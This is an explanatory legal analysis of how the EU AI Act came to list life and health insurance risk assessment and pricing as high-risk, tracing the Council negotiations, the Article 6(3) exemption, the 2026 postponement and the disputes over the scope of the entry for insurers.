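# Life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure in the EU AI Act's high-risk list

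## How the AI Act lists high-risk systems and how the list was negotiated

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on systems classed as high-risk. Annex III lists uses of AI that make a system high-risk. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wrote the first version of the list in 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, later added two uses: risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and safety components of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud and data centre services.

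Life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure went through the same negotiation, and the same general rules determine what a listing means for an insurer or a cloud company. The two areas otherwise have little in common. An insurer's pricing model affects what one person pays for cover, while a faulty safety component in a data centre can affect everyone who depends on the services it hosts.

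### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 6* page, part of its online edition of the Act, gives the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk. The first way to qualify is based on product safety law. Existing EU safety rules cover toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods, and some of these products need a check by an outside body before they go on sale. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs this check, or a safety component of one.

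Annex III is the second route to high-risk status, and it contains both of the Council's additions. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the uses specified in the annex count. A system can therefore fall within an area without being listed, as software that prices car insurance does, because the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance.

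Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system. An insurer that builds a pricing model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

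The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this works in practice. The Commission considers a system high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not change the classification if the provider's own examples or advertising promote them. This reading stretches the definition a little, because the definition starts from what the provider intends, and a company that sells a general-purpose assistant might well contest it. But the opposite reading would let providers avoid the high-risk classification by describing their systems vaguely.

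The European Commission reasons in the draft that having a human make the final decision does not change a system's risk class, because it does not change what the system is for. A customer, such as an insurer or infrastructure operator, can also become a provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, an insurer would take on the provider's duties if it used a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk to price individual health policies.

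### What a listing entails

A listing is not a ban. The provider may sell or use the system once it meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act:

- Article 9: a risk management process
- Article 10: training, validation and test data of adequate quality, including an examination for bias
- Article 11: technical documentation, ready before the system goes on the market
- Article 12: automatic logs of the system's operation
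- Article 13: instructions that allow the deployer to understand and use the system properly
- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system and override or stop it
- Article 15: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Some of these tasks are done once, while others are ongoing. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes risk management as a continuous process with regular review throughout the system's life.

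Providers check their own compliance for most of Annex III. Notified bodies, the outside assessors under EU law, currently have a role only for the biometric systems on the list, according to the recitals (the reasons given before the articles) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. So the AI Act does not require an insurer or a data centre operator to get outside approval before it switches on a high-risk system. The provider must register the system in an EU database or, for critical infrastructure, at national level. National market surveillance authorities can then check the provider's work.

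### From the Commission's proposal to the Council's list

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to a law of this type, and each first settles its own position. In the Council, the presidency rotates among member states every six months. The presidency drafts compromise texts, collects the other governments' objections and revises the drafts.

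The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note dated 25 November 2022 (document 14954/22), traces the negotiations from workshops held under the Portuguese presidency in spring 2021. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of that year, produced the first compromise text. It covered only Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, but these included the classification rules and the list of high-risk uses. The additions of insurance and critical digital infrastructure both date from this draft. France redrafted the remaining articles and annexes and presented the first complete text on 17 June 2022. The Czech presidency followed with a second, third and fourth compromise, and prepared the final version after meetings on 25 October and 8 November.

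Coreper, the committee of the governments' ambassadors in Brussels, agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send that version to the ministers unchanged. The ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022 as the Council's general approach, or negotiating position. By then no government was willing to block the text over the two new entries, though the vote does not show how many had wanted them.

The note also gives the balance of changes to Annex III. Three uses came off the list:

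- the detection of deepfakes by law enforcement authorities
- crime analytics
- the verification of the authenticity of travel documents

The two additions were critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. All three deletions eased the burden on police or border authorities, which are the governments' own services, while the additions fall largely on companies. The note's summary of changes includes no reasons for them, so it neither supports nor rules out self-interest as an explanation.

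The Council's text set out criteria for adding systems to the list, and a recital explained that the existing entries rest on the same criteria. They include how widely a system is used, the harm it has already caused, how many people it can affect, and whether those people can realistically opt out of the result. They also include imbalances of power or knowledge between the user of the system and the person affected, how easily the outcome can be reversed, and what protection other EU law already offers. The case for insurance rests on the weak position of someone who needs health cover against the insurer, while the case for digital infrastructure rests on the number of people a failure could affect.

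The Council also made the list easier to shorten. The original proposal let the Commission add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Council's general approach let the Commission remove uses as well, and the final Act keeps that power. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. In principle, the Commission could remove either life and health insurance or critical digital infrastructure from Annex III this way, without a new law.

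Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then worked out a common text in meetings known as trilogues. They reached political agreement in December 2023 and kept both additions. The Act took its final form in 2024 and entered into force on 1 August that year.

### From "purely accessory" output to the Article 6(3) exemption

A list of uses covers trivial systems as well as important ones. A program that translates a medical report for an insurance underwriter contributes to risk assessment, but much less than a model that sets the premium. The Council therefore added a second test for all of Annex III. In its press release on the general approach, *Council of EU* (2022), it described the test as a "horizontal layer" on top of the classification.

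The test was how much the system's output mattered to the action or decision that followed. If the output was "purely accessory", the system was not high-risk. The Council of the EU gave translation for informative purposes and document management as examples of output with only minor relevance. According to the recital, information from profiling should not typically count as accessory. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or economic situation.

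The final Act keeps the idea and rebuilds the test. Article 6(3) starts from risk: a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes the case where it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider can rely on this exemption if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
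- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The Council had treated listed systems that profile people as typically high-risk. The drafters made this an absolute rule, so such a system is always high-risk, however modest its task. This affects the two additions very differently. Pricing a person's life or health cover usually means evaluating that person from personal data, which leaves little room for the exemption. A component that protects a data centre will often process no personal data, so its provider can at least argue that it meets one of the four conditions for exemption.

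The four conditions give a provider something more definite to check than the Council's single question did. They still leave room for dispute, because "preparatory" can describe almost anything that happens before a decision. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to close the obvious loophole. If a company splits a system into modules that each look harmless but together materially influence a decision about an individual, the modules count as one system and lose the exemption. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A function can still qualify for the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not shape the decision.

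Human review does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, but it can matter at this stage. How people work with the system may help show that its task is preparatory, or that it only improves work a person has finished. Adding a human sign-off is not enough if the system in fact drives the decision.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market or into service, give the documentation to the national authority on request, and register the system even though it has judged it not high-risk. In the 2026 amendment, legislators removed two of the items the provider had to enter in the register but kept the registration duty, so authorities can still use the register to look for doubtful exemptions.

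### The timetable and the guidelines in December 2026

The duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the product duties to 2 August 2028.

The legislators' main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, traces the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that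 deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

If a provider lawfully put a system on the market or into service before the new start date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers further units of the same type and model. An insurer whose pricing system is running before 2 December 2027 can therefore avoid the new duties as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

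The guidelines are also late. Article 6 required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, reports that the Commission extended the comment deadline from 23 June to 23 July and aimed to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. In September its help-desk page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described them as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. Until a case reaches the Court, the draft is the best available evidence of how the Commission would classify a particular system.

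## How life and health insurance came onto the list

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not list insurance. The Council first added AI in every kind of insurance, then deleted that entry, and later added a much narrower one. Parliament wrote its own version, but the final Act largely follows the Council's.

| Stage | Insurance uses on the list | Exemption for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | – |
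| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Point 5(d): premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment in all insurance | No |
| Second Czech draft, July 2022 | None: entry deleted | – |
| Third Czech draft, September 2022 | None | – |
| Fourth Czech draft, October 2022 | Point 5(e): risk assessment and pricing for products that "include life and health insurance" | Yes |
| General approach, December 2022 | Point 5(d): risk assessment and pricing of natural persons in life and health insurance | Yes |
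| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Decisions on whether natural persons are eligible for health and life insurance | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Point 5(c): same uses as in the general approach | No |

### Slovenia lists all insurance

In October 2021 the Slovenian presidency asked the governments for written comments on the first 29 articles of the proposal, and 18 of them replied. It based its draft on those replies and on discussions in the Council. The summary of changes in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) mentions insurance together with two other additions, digital infrastructure and the control of emissions and pollution, but gives no reason for any of the three. The general approach no longer included the emissions entry.

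The insurance entry covered systems for "insurance premium setting, underwritings and claims assessments". Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept a risk, and on what terms. The entry applied to all types of insurance, for businesses as well as individuals, including health policies, travel policies and fire cover for a warehouse. It had no exemption for small firms, unlike the credit scoring entry in the same point.

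The case for adding some kind of insurance was obvious. The Commission had listed public benefits, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services under essential private and public services. *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog from the insurance software company msg insurance suite, pointed out that this was the only area of the list where insurance could fit, and that the Commission had left it out. Like credit scoring, underwriting uses personal data to estimate how risky a customer is, and the result affects whether the customer gets the service and what it costs. But this argument is strongest for cover that people badly need, and the Slovenian entry included far more than that.

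### The Czech presidency removes the entry

The incoming Czech presidency reopened the list in June 2022. According to the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), some governments feared that the broad terms of Annex III would cover systems unlikely to cause serious harm. There were calls to keep only uses that were "clearly defined and identifiable and based on impact assessment". The presidency asked the governments whether to keep the list, delete uses, add uses or make the wording more precise.

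They debated the paper on 5 July. The presidency then picked the options with the widest support and wrote them into its second compromise text, document 11124/22, according to the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022). The Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents dates that draft to 15 July 2022 (*Second Presidency compromise text*, 2022). This draft removed insurance, as shown by Italy's and Poland's protests against the deletion in their comments on it.

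Neither the options paper nor the news agency report on the July draft, Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*, mentions insurance, but it is fairly safe to infer why the entry was deleted. The Slovenian entry was about as broad as an insurance entry could be and had no impact assessment to support it, so it failed both of the tests that some governments wanted to apply.

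The presidency's July draft deleted the insurance entry, though the presidency could have sharpened the wording instead, as it did three months later. The same draft introduced the "purely accessory" test. The options paper had presented a shorter list and an extra test as two ways to ease the burden on providers, which governments could combine, and the July draft applied both to insurers.

### Italy, Poland and Germany want insurance back

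The governments had until 2 September 2022 to comment. Italy told the Council of the EU that it "strongly opposes the elimination" of insurance from the high-risk list. It argued that leaving insurance out could harm consumers and would create different rules within one financial market, because banks' credit scoring would be high-risk while insurers' systems would not.

Italy's proposal was even broader than Slovenia's. Italy wanted to list AI systems "intended to be used in the insurance sector" and have the Commission decide which ones were high-risk, together with the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates insurance supervision. This would have involved people who know insurance, but it would have left insurers without a fixed list in the law itself, which other governments were asking for at the time.

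Poland wanted the Slovenian wording restored unchanged. In its comments to the Council of the EU, it argued that AI systems used in insurance can affect people's livelihoods as much as those that decide on public assistance. The comparison was clever because the Commission itself had put public assistance on the list. But it is much more convincing for health or life insurance than for travel insurance, and Poland did not distinguish between them.

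Germany asked for an entry limited to health and long-term care insurance, leaving out life insurance. The entry would cover premiums, underwriting, claims and decisions on benefits. Germany argued that insurers process highly sensitive data in these areas and that their decisions can have especially far-reaching consequences. It also considered its statutory social insurance schemes to be already covered by the entry on public benefits, and asked the Commission to confirm this.

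Germany wanted health insurance on the list, although it accepted much of the case against listing insurance. It agreed that insurers already face extensive regulation and strict supervision, and that in principle they should be governed by the law of their own sector rather than the AI Act.

To support their positions, Italy cited EIOPA's suggestion that European authorities should identify the riskiest uses, and Germany cited EIOPA's view that insurance law should come first. The two ideas are compatible, since an authority that prefers sector rules would want a say in which uses the AI Act covers. But EIOPA's support for the entry was clearly more qualified than Italy's comments alone suggest.

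The other side is harder to identify, because the options paper refers only to "some Member States" and every government had accepted the compromise by November.

### The October draft narrows the entry to life and health

Insurance was still missing from the third Czech draft in September. After discussing that draft, the governments sent comments on the points they felt most strongly about, and the presidency spoke to them individually. On 19 October the presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), with a new point 5(e). In the cover note, it explained that it wanted to "reinsert some specific use cases from the area of insurance".

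The narrowing to life and health dates from October, though accounts of the negotiations differ on the timing. Annex III of the October draft already limits the entry to risk assessment and pricing for "insurance products that include life and health insurance". The news site PYMNTS called insurance a "heated topic" in the Council and reported a final tweak in the text that went to the ambassadors in November.

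The November text changed the wording, which may explain the confusion. The phrase "products that include life and health insurance" could mean packages in which life or health cover is one part, or insurance products in general, with life and health as examples. The general approach refers simply to life and health insurance, and adds that the assessment and pricing must relate to natural persons. That wording clearly excludes an insurer's pricing of a company's property cover.

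The October draft covered only life and health insurance, while the Slovenian entry had covered every type, including car, home and travel. The draft also dropped claims assessment. It replaced "underwriting" with "risk assessment", which was a smaller change because assessing the applicant's risk is the core of underwriting.

None of the three governments got exactly what it had asked for. The result was closest to Germany's proposal, but it covered life insurance instead of long-term care and left out claims assessment. That omission is the hardest part to justify on the Council's own reasoning, because a patient whose health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment may suffer more than one who pays too high a premium. The cover note does not explain why premiums are covered and claims are not.

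### The reasons in recital 37

The Council's justification, in recital 37 of the October version, is that insurers increasingly use AI for risk assessment and pricing, and that badly designed, developed or used systems can have serious consequences for people's life and health, "including financial exclusion and discrimination". An earlier version mentioned only people's life. The Council added health when it narrowed the entry, so the justification matched the products on the list.

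This justification is short for a costly classification. It gives no figures on how many insurers use AI and no examples of harm, though the mechanism can be inferred. A model trained on past customers may set prices too high for some groups because the data represent them badly, or because it relies on a stand-in for disability or ethnic origin, such as a postcode. People who then cannot afford cover are financially excluded, and those without health insurance may go without treatment.

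The recital does not mention that even an accurate model can lead to exclusion. Insurers charge by risk, and may use a very accurate model to identify people who are likely to fall ill and price them out of the market. The Act's duties on data quality, bias and accuracy are aimed mainly at models that get the risk wrong. They do not limit how much more an insurer may charge someone whose risk really is high. Any such limits come from insurance and equality law, which the AI Act leaves in place. The recital's argument is therefore good as a case against discrimination by careless design, but weaker as a case that a high-risk listing will prevent exclusion.

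### The exemption for small firms

The October draft exempted systems that micro and small enterprises put into service for their own use. Under the EU definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. The firm had to be both the provider and the user of the system, so a small software company that sold a pricing model to a large insurer would not have qualified, and neither would a small insurer that used a large vendor's model.

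The Council modelled the insurance exemption on credit scoring, where the Commission had already exempted small-scale providers. The Commission justified that exemption in Recital 37 by the very limited impact of such firms and the alternatives available to customers. In October the Council gave no separate reason for insurance. In the general approach it gave one, consistency across financial services, and made clear that the exemption was for firms selling their own insurance products.

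The original argument does not apply very well to insurance, though consistency is a reasonable aim. An applicant turned down by one small lender can often try another, but someone with a serious illness may find that every health insurer asks about it, leaving them no real alternative. A small insurer can harm fewer people than a large one, but the harm to each person is just as great.

The final Act leaves out the exemption for both credit scoring and insurance, following Parliament's position. Small firms get some relief under the Act, such as simplified technical documentation and lower caps on fines, but a small life insurer that builds its own pricing model must meet the same basic requirements as a large one.

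### The insurers' objection

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, objected on 6 December 2022, the day the ministers adopted the general approach. It said that the Council had added insurance without an impact assessment and that insurers were already supervised.

The first complaint is largely correct. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment accompanied a proposal with no insurance entry, so it cannot have covered the costs and benefits of wording that the Council wrote in October 2022. The cover notes to the Council's drafts mention no later assessment of insurance. Germany had asked the presidency and the Commission for a thorough analysis of how far existing financial and insurance rules already dealt with the same issues.

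The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the note that went to the ministers, made a detailed impact assessment a condition for applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but set no similar condition for insurance. The governments that had wanted a list "based on impact assessment" in the summer evidently dropped the point.

The entry could still be right, but without an assessment, nobody had shown whether the benefits for applicants outweighed the costs, some of which insurers are likely to pass on in premiums.

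The argument from existing supervision is weaker. Existing EU rules regulate insurers closely but do not cover everything the AI Act requires. Solvency II, the main directive on insurance supervision, requires insurers to hold enough capital and have sound governance, and the rules on insurance distribution require sellers to treat customers fairly. EU data protection law restricts the use of health data, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums. But a solvent insurer can still use a pricing model that treats disabled applicants unfairly, and Solvency II does not require it to examine the training data for that kind of bias.

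The objection that supervision is enough for insurers would also apply to banks, which are closely supervised too. Yet the Commission had put credit scoring on the list from the start, so anyone who makes the objection would have to explain why supervision is not enough for banks. Italy made this point when it argued against having two sets of rules in one financial market.

The insurers had a stronger case on duplication, and the Council partly accommodated them. Its drafts made the national financial supervisor the default authority for checking financial institutions' compliance with the AI Act. The fourth Czech draft let governments choose another authority in justified cases and brought the duties on quality management closer to those in sector law. An insurer may therefore deal with an authority it already knows, but it must still meet two sets of requirements.

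### From eligibility to risk assessment and pricing

Parliament also wanted life and health insurance on the list, but described the use differently from the Council. Its June 2023 amendments covered systems that make or materially influence decisions on a person's eligibility for health or life insurance, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), which compares the texts under negotiation.

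The difference matters most for price. Suppose an insurer accepts every applicant for life cover, but its model triples the premium for a person with diabetes. Under Parliament's wording, the insurer could have argued that the model was not used to decide eligibility, because the applicant could still buy the policy. A court might have ruled that an unaffordable offer amounts to a refusal, but the applicant would have needed that ruling. The Council's wording covers the model directly because the model sets a price for an individual.

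Parliament's wording was wider in one respect. "Eligibility" would have covered systems that decide whether an applicant qualifies without assessing risk, for instance by checking whether the applicant lives in the right country or belongs to the right professional scheme. "Risk assessment and pricing" probably does not cover them. These checks tend to be simple, so the loss seems small compared with the gain from covering premiums. Neither institution proposed to bring back claims assessment.

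The trilogue negotiators chose the Council's description of the use and dropped its exemption for small firms. They left Parliament's phrase about materially influencing a decision out of the insurance entry, but a similar idea became part of the Article 6(3) exemption, which applies to the whole list.

The reasons changed too. Recital 58 of the final Act keeps the Council's warning about financial exclusion and discrimination, and adds from Parliament's text that these systems can significantly affect people's livelihood and infringe their fundamental rights. It leaves out Parliament's example of such an infringement, limited access to healthcare. The reference to livelihood makes the justification similar to Poland's in 2022, which compared insurance with public assistance.

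## Which insurance systems the final text covers

Point 5(c) of Annex III has four conditions: the software must be an AI system, its provider must intend it for risk assessment and pricing, the assessment or price must relate to natural persons (people rather than companies), and the insurance must be life or health cover.

In a hypothetical example, a 40-year-old woman applies for 20-year term life insurance, which pays out only if she dies within those 20 years. Most applicants her age pay €20 a month. The insurer's machine-learning model, trained on past customers' records, predicts from her health, job and habits that she is more likely than average to die in that time, and sets her premium at €28. Over the full term, she pays €1,920 more than most applicants her age.

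This model meets all four conditions, so it is high-risk. The insurer may still charge her €28, but it has to build, document and monitor the model as the Act requires. Small changes to the facts can change the result, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 settle only some of these cases.

### Risk assessment, pricing or both

Because the entry says "risk assessment and pricing", an insurer could argue that it covers only systems that do both. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that either is enough, since a risk assessment alone can lead the insurer to refuse cover. This reading is sensible, though not the most literal, because otherwise an insurer could try to avoid the rules by using one system to score applicants and another to turn the scores into premiums.

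The Commission defines risk assessment broadly, as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, deny, revoke or deliver cover, or to set or change terms such as exclusions, deductibles and policy limits. A model that left the woman's premium at €20 but excluded deaths from heart disease would therefore count too, as would one that changed her terms years later.

Claims handling falls outside the entry. Suppose the woman dies and her family claims on the policy. A system that checks whether the claim is valid, or calculates the payment, compares her death with the policy terms and does not assess anyone's risk. The Commission's example concerns health insurance, but the same reasoning applies to life cover. This reading also fits the drafting history, because the Council dropped claims assessment in October 2022.

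The boundary is less clear if the insurer's system reviews the health answers in a policyholder's application to find grounds for cancelling the contract. That is close to underwriting after the fact, and the Commission's definition includes decisions to revoke cover, so a supervisor could reasonably treat such a system as high-risk.

Whether fraud detection is high-risk depends on how the insurer builds it. A separate system that looks for forged medical certificates is outside the entry. But if the fraud check is part of the model that sets premiums, the whole model is still high-risk. Unlike the credit scoring entry, the insurance entry has no explicit exception for fraud detection.

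The Commission treats capital calculations similarly. A system that only calculates how much capital an insurer must hold against future claims is not high-risk, but one that also sets premiums is. Two separate systems can exchange results without both becoming high-risk, though deciding whether they are really separate will require a case-by-case assessment.

### Individuals and groups

Natural persons include sole traders and other self-employed people. A system that assesses both people and companies meets this condition, while one intended only for companies does not.

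The draft guidelines have no example of a policy bought by an employer, such as life cover for its whole staff, so whether the entry applies probably depends on how the insurer calculates the price. If the insurer's model evaluates each employee's health and adds up the results, it assesses natural persons, even if the employer pays. If the model uses only the company's industry, headcount and past claims, the insurer has a good argument that it is outside the entry.

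The closest example in the draft supports a broad reading. In this example, an AI system predicts a risk group's yearly medical costs and may add expenses and a profit margin. The total becomes the premium for the group's members. The Commission considers this high-risk even though the system need not assess anyone individually. Employees who pay part of the premium for a group policy would be in much the same position as those members.

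Yet the Commission leaves out systems for designing life insurance products, including those that recommend pricing models for particular groups of customers. The difference seems to be that a design tool sets the framework for an insurer's later pricing, while the group model produces a premium that somebody pays.

### Which products count as life or health insurance

The Act does not define life or health insurance for this purpose. The Commission relies mainly on the insurance classes in the Solvency II directive and adds some products by comparing their effects on people.

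| Product | In scope under the draft? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | Yes | Solvency II life classes |
| Accident and sickness insurance | Yes | It usually pays for medical treatment |
| Private long-term care insurance | Yes | Its effects on livelihood, life and health are similar |
| Credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes | It is life insurance, whatever its function |
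| Private health cover on top of a public system | Yes | It is still an essential private service |
| Personal pension products | Partly | They can significantly affect livelihood in old age |
| Insurance-based investment products | No | None given |
| Car and home insurance | No | The entry does not list them |

Germany's request in 2022 included long-term care insurance. The Council left it out of the wording, but the Commission now interprets the wording as covering it.

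If a similar model had raised the woman's car insurance premium from €20 to €28, it would not be high-risk. But some car policies include accident cover for the driver, and the Commission counts accident insurance as health insurance, so a model that prices this cover could be high-risk.

The exclusion of insurance-based investment products is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The Solvency II life classes include life insurance linked to investment funds, which is a common insurance-based investment product, so the Commission seems to have both included and excluded it.

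Whether the insurance entry covers pensions is disputed. Paragraph 317 of the draft guidelines includes personal pension products where they could significantly affect an older person's livelihood. PensionsEurope (2026), the federation of national pension fund associations, wants the Commission to delete this because the entry names only life and health insurance, and guidelines cannot extend a law. It argues that if the Commission thinks pensions carry comparable risks, it should use the Act's procedure for amending the list. PensionsEurope also objects that the phrase about livelihood gives providers no clear boundary.

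The Commission argues that the entry exists to protect people's livelihood, which for many pensioners depends on a pension. That would be a good reason to add pensions to the list, but it does not make a pension fund an insurer. PensionsEurope has the better legal argument about products that are not insurance.

The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems to. A pension that an insurer pays as a lifelong annuity is already life insurance under Solvency II, and the insurer has to estimate how long the customer will live. A plain retirement savings plan requires no such estimate, so the Act would have little risk assessment to regulate.

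### Whether a linear model is an AI system

Insurers have priced policies with generalised linear models (GLMs) for decades. An actuary chooses the relevant characteristics, such as age and smoking, and software calculates from past claims how much weight each should have. In a version commonly used for pricing, the logarithm of the expected cost is a weighted sum:

log(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

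Each x is a characteristic of the customer and each b is its weight. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original amounts, so each characteristic multiplies the price by a factor. With a base premium of €20 and a factor of 1.4 for smokers (again illustrative), a smoker pays €28. Generalised additive models (GAMs) work similarly but let the effect of a characteristic follow a curve.

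The woman could therefore pay €28 under either a GLM or a more complex model, but the Act might protect her only if the more complex model is used. The Act applies to systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude systems used to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats their long use as one sign of this.

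Actuaries disagree about what this means. The Actuarial Association of Europe, which represents the national actuarial bodies, concludes in *The AAE supports EIOPA’s call* (2026) that GLMs fall outside the core definition. The German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), thinks the guidelines leave considerable room for interpretation on linear and logistic regression. DAV is right about the wording, because the passage is about software that helps an optimisation method run faster, and a model that sets a person's life insurance premium is not obviously software of that kind.

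On 13 April 2026 EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, wrote to Parliament, the Council and the Commission asking them to exclude GLMs and GAMs "under human supervision" from the entry, as part of the amendment they were then negotiating. EIOPA's Board of Supervisors had agreed the letter. The national insurance supervisors, which are likely to enforce the rules, sit on that board. The profession that builds the models also made this request.

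EIOPA argued that generalised linear models, in use since the 1980s, are not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe added that people must calibrate these models and make any material change to them, and that experts can readily check the results. It also argued that a broad classification would divert supervisors from newer and less understood systems.

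The legislators evidently did not adopt the exclusion, because EIOPA pressed the Commission for it again on 10 July in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The actuaries also widened their own request. In their response to the draft, summarised in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), they ask the Commission to confirm that mortality tables and Cox models (which estimate the time until an event such as death) are not AI systems either.

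The need for human recalibration doesn't show that GLMs lack the autonomy of an AI system, because many neural networks also stay the same until people retrain them, and everyone accepts that those are AI. Human supervision adds little to the argument from autonomy, because in the Commission's view it has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III.

The actuaries' best argument is that GLMs are transparent. Anyone with access to a GLM can see if it charges more in certain postcodes, while a complex model may hide the same effect. But a visible factor can still discriminate, and transparency has more to do with how easily an insurer can comply than with whether the model is AI. The actuaries took a more moderate position in the Actuarial Association of Europe's *European Commission Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), accepting high-risk treatment for GLM deployments that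 directly determine access, pricing or coverage, as the model in the woman's case does.

Whether a fixed linear model counts as AI under the Act therefore depends on where its weights came from. If actuaries set every weight by hand, the model follows rules that people alone defined, and the Act's recitals exclude such systems from the definition of AI. If software derived the weights from past data, the model may still count as AI even if the weights were later frozen, because the definition does not require a system to keep learning. An insurer with such a model would be wise to prepare for high-risk status until the Commission or a court decides.

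### Why the Article 6(3) exemption rarely helps

A model that meets the four conditions cannot be exempted under Article 6(3) if it profiles people. The model in the woman's case profiles her, because it uses her personal data to predict how likely she is to die.

According to the Commission, simply sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it depends on the purpose. An insurer that sorts applicants by age to predict their claims is drawing a conclusion about each of them, so even a crude pricing model is likely to involve profiling.

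The exemption is more useful for systems that support the pricing model. A system that converts scanned medical reports into text, or returns incomplete forms to applicants, might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. If it also marked some reports as more relevant than others, that would involve a value judgement, and the system would probably lose the exemption. Models that price a group without personal data do not profile anyone, but they would still have to meet one of the exemption's four conditions, such as performing a preparatory task, and setting a premium is unlikely to count as one.

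The Actuarial Association of Europe has asked for practical guidance on profiling in individual pricing, and the Commission's section on insurance gives no example of an exempt system.

### Duties that matter most for insurers

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Most private companies do not have to do this unless they provide public services, but insurers that use systems under point 5(c) and lenders that use AI for credit scoring do.

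The insurer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify which groups of people the system is likely to affect and what specific harm they could suffer. It then has to explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Once the assessment is done, the insurer notifies the supervisory authority of the results. The article sets no level of risk at which the insurer must abandon the system.

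A method for such assessments already exists, though not specifically for insurers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a note that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research department, aimed at researchers seeking EU funding. Users of the method rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high and do not average the results, so a life insurer could not offset a high risk of discrimination with good data protection. The note lists life and health insurance pricing among the uses that can affect consumer protection, but it is not official guidance.

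Under Article 74, the national financial supervisor remains the default enforcer when an insurer's use of a high-risk system is directly connected with its financial services. The supervisor would check an insurer's pricing model, but not necessarily the software the insurer uses to hire staff. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. According to EIOPA's *Regulatory framework applicable to AI systems in the insurance sector*, insurers under Solvency II also get limited relief from overlapping duties, for example on risk management and on monitoring AI systems after launch.

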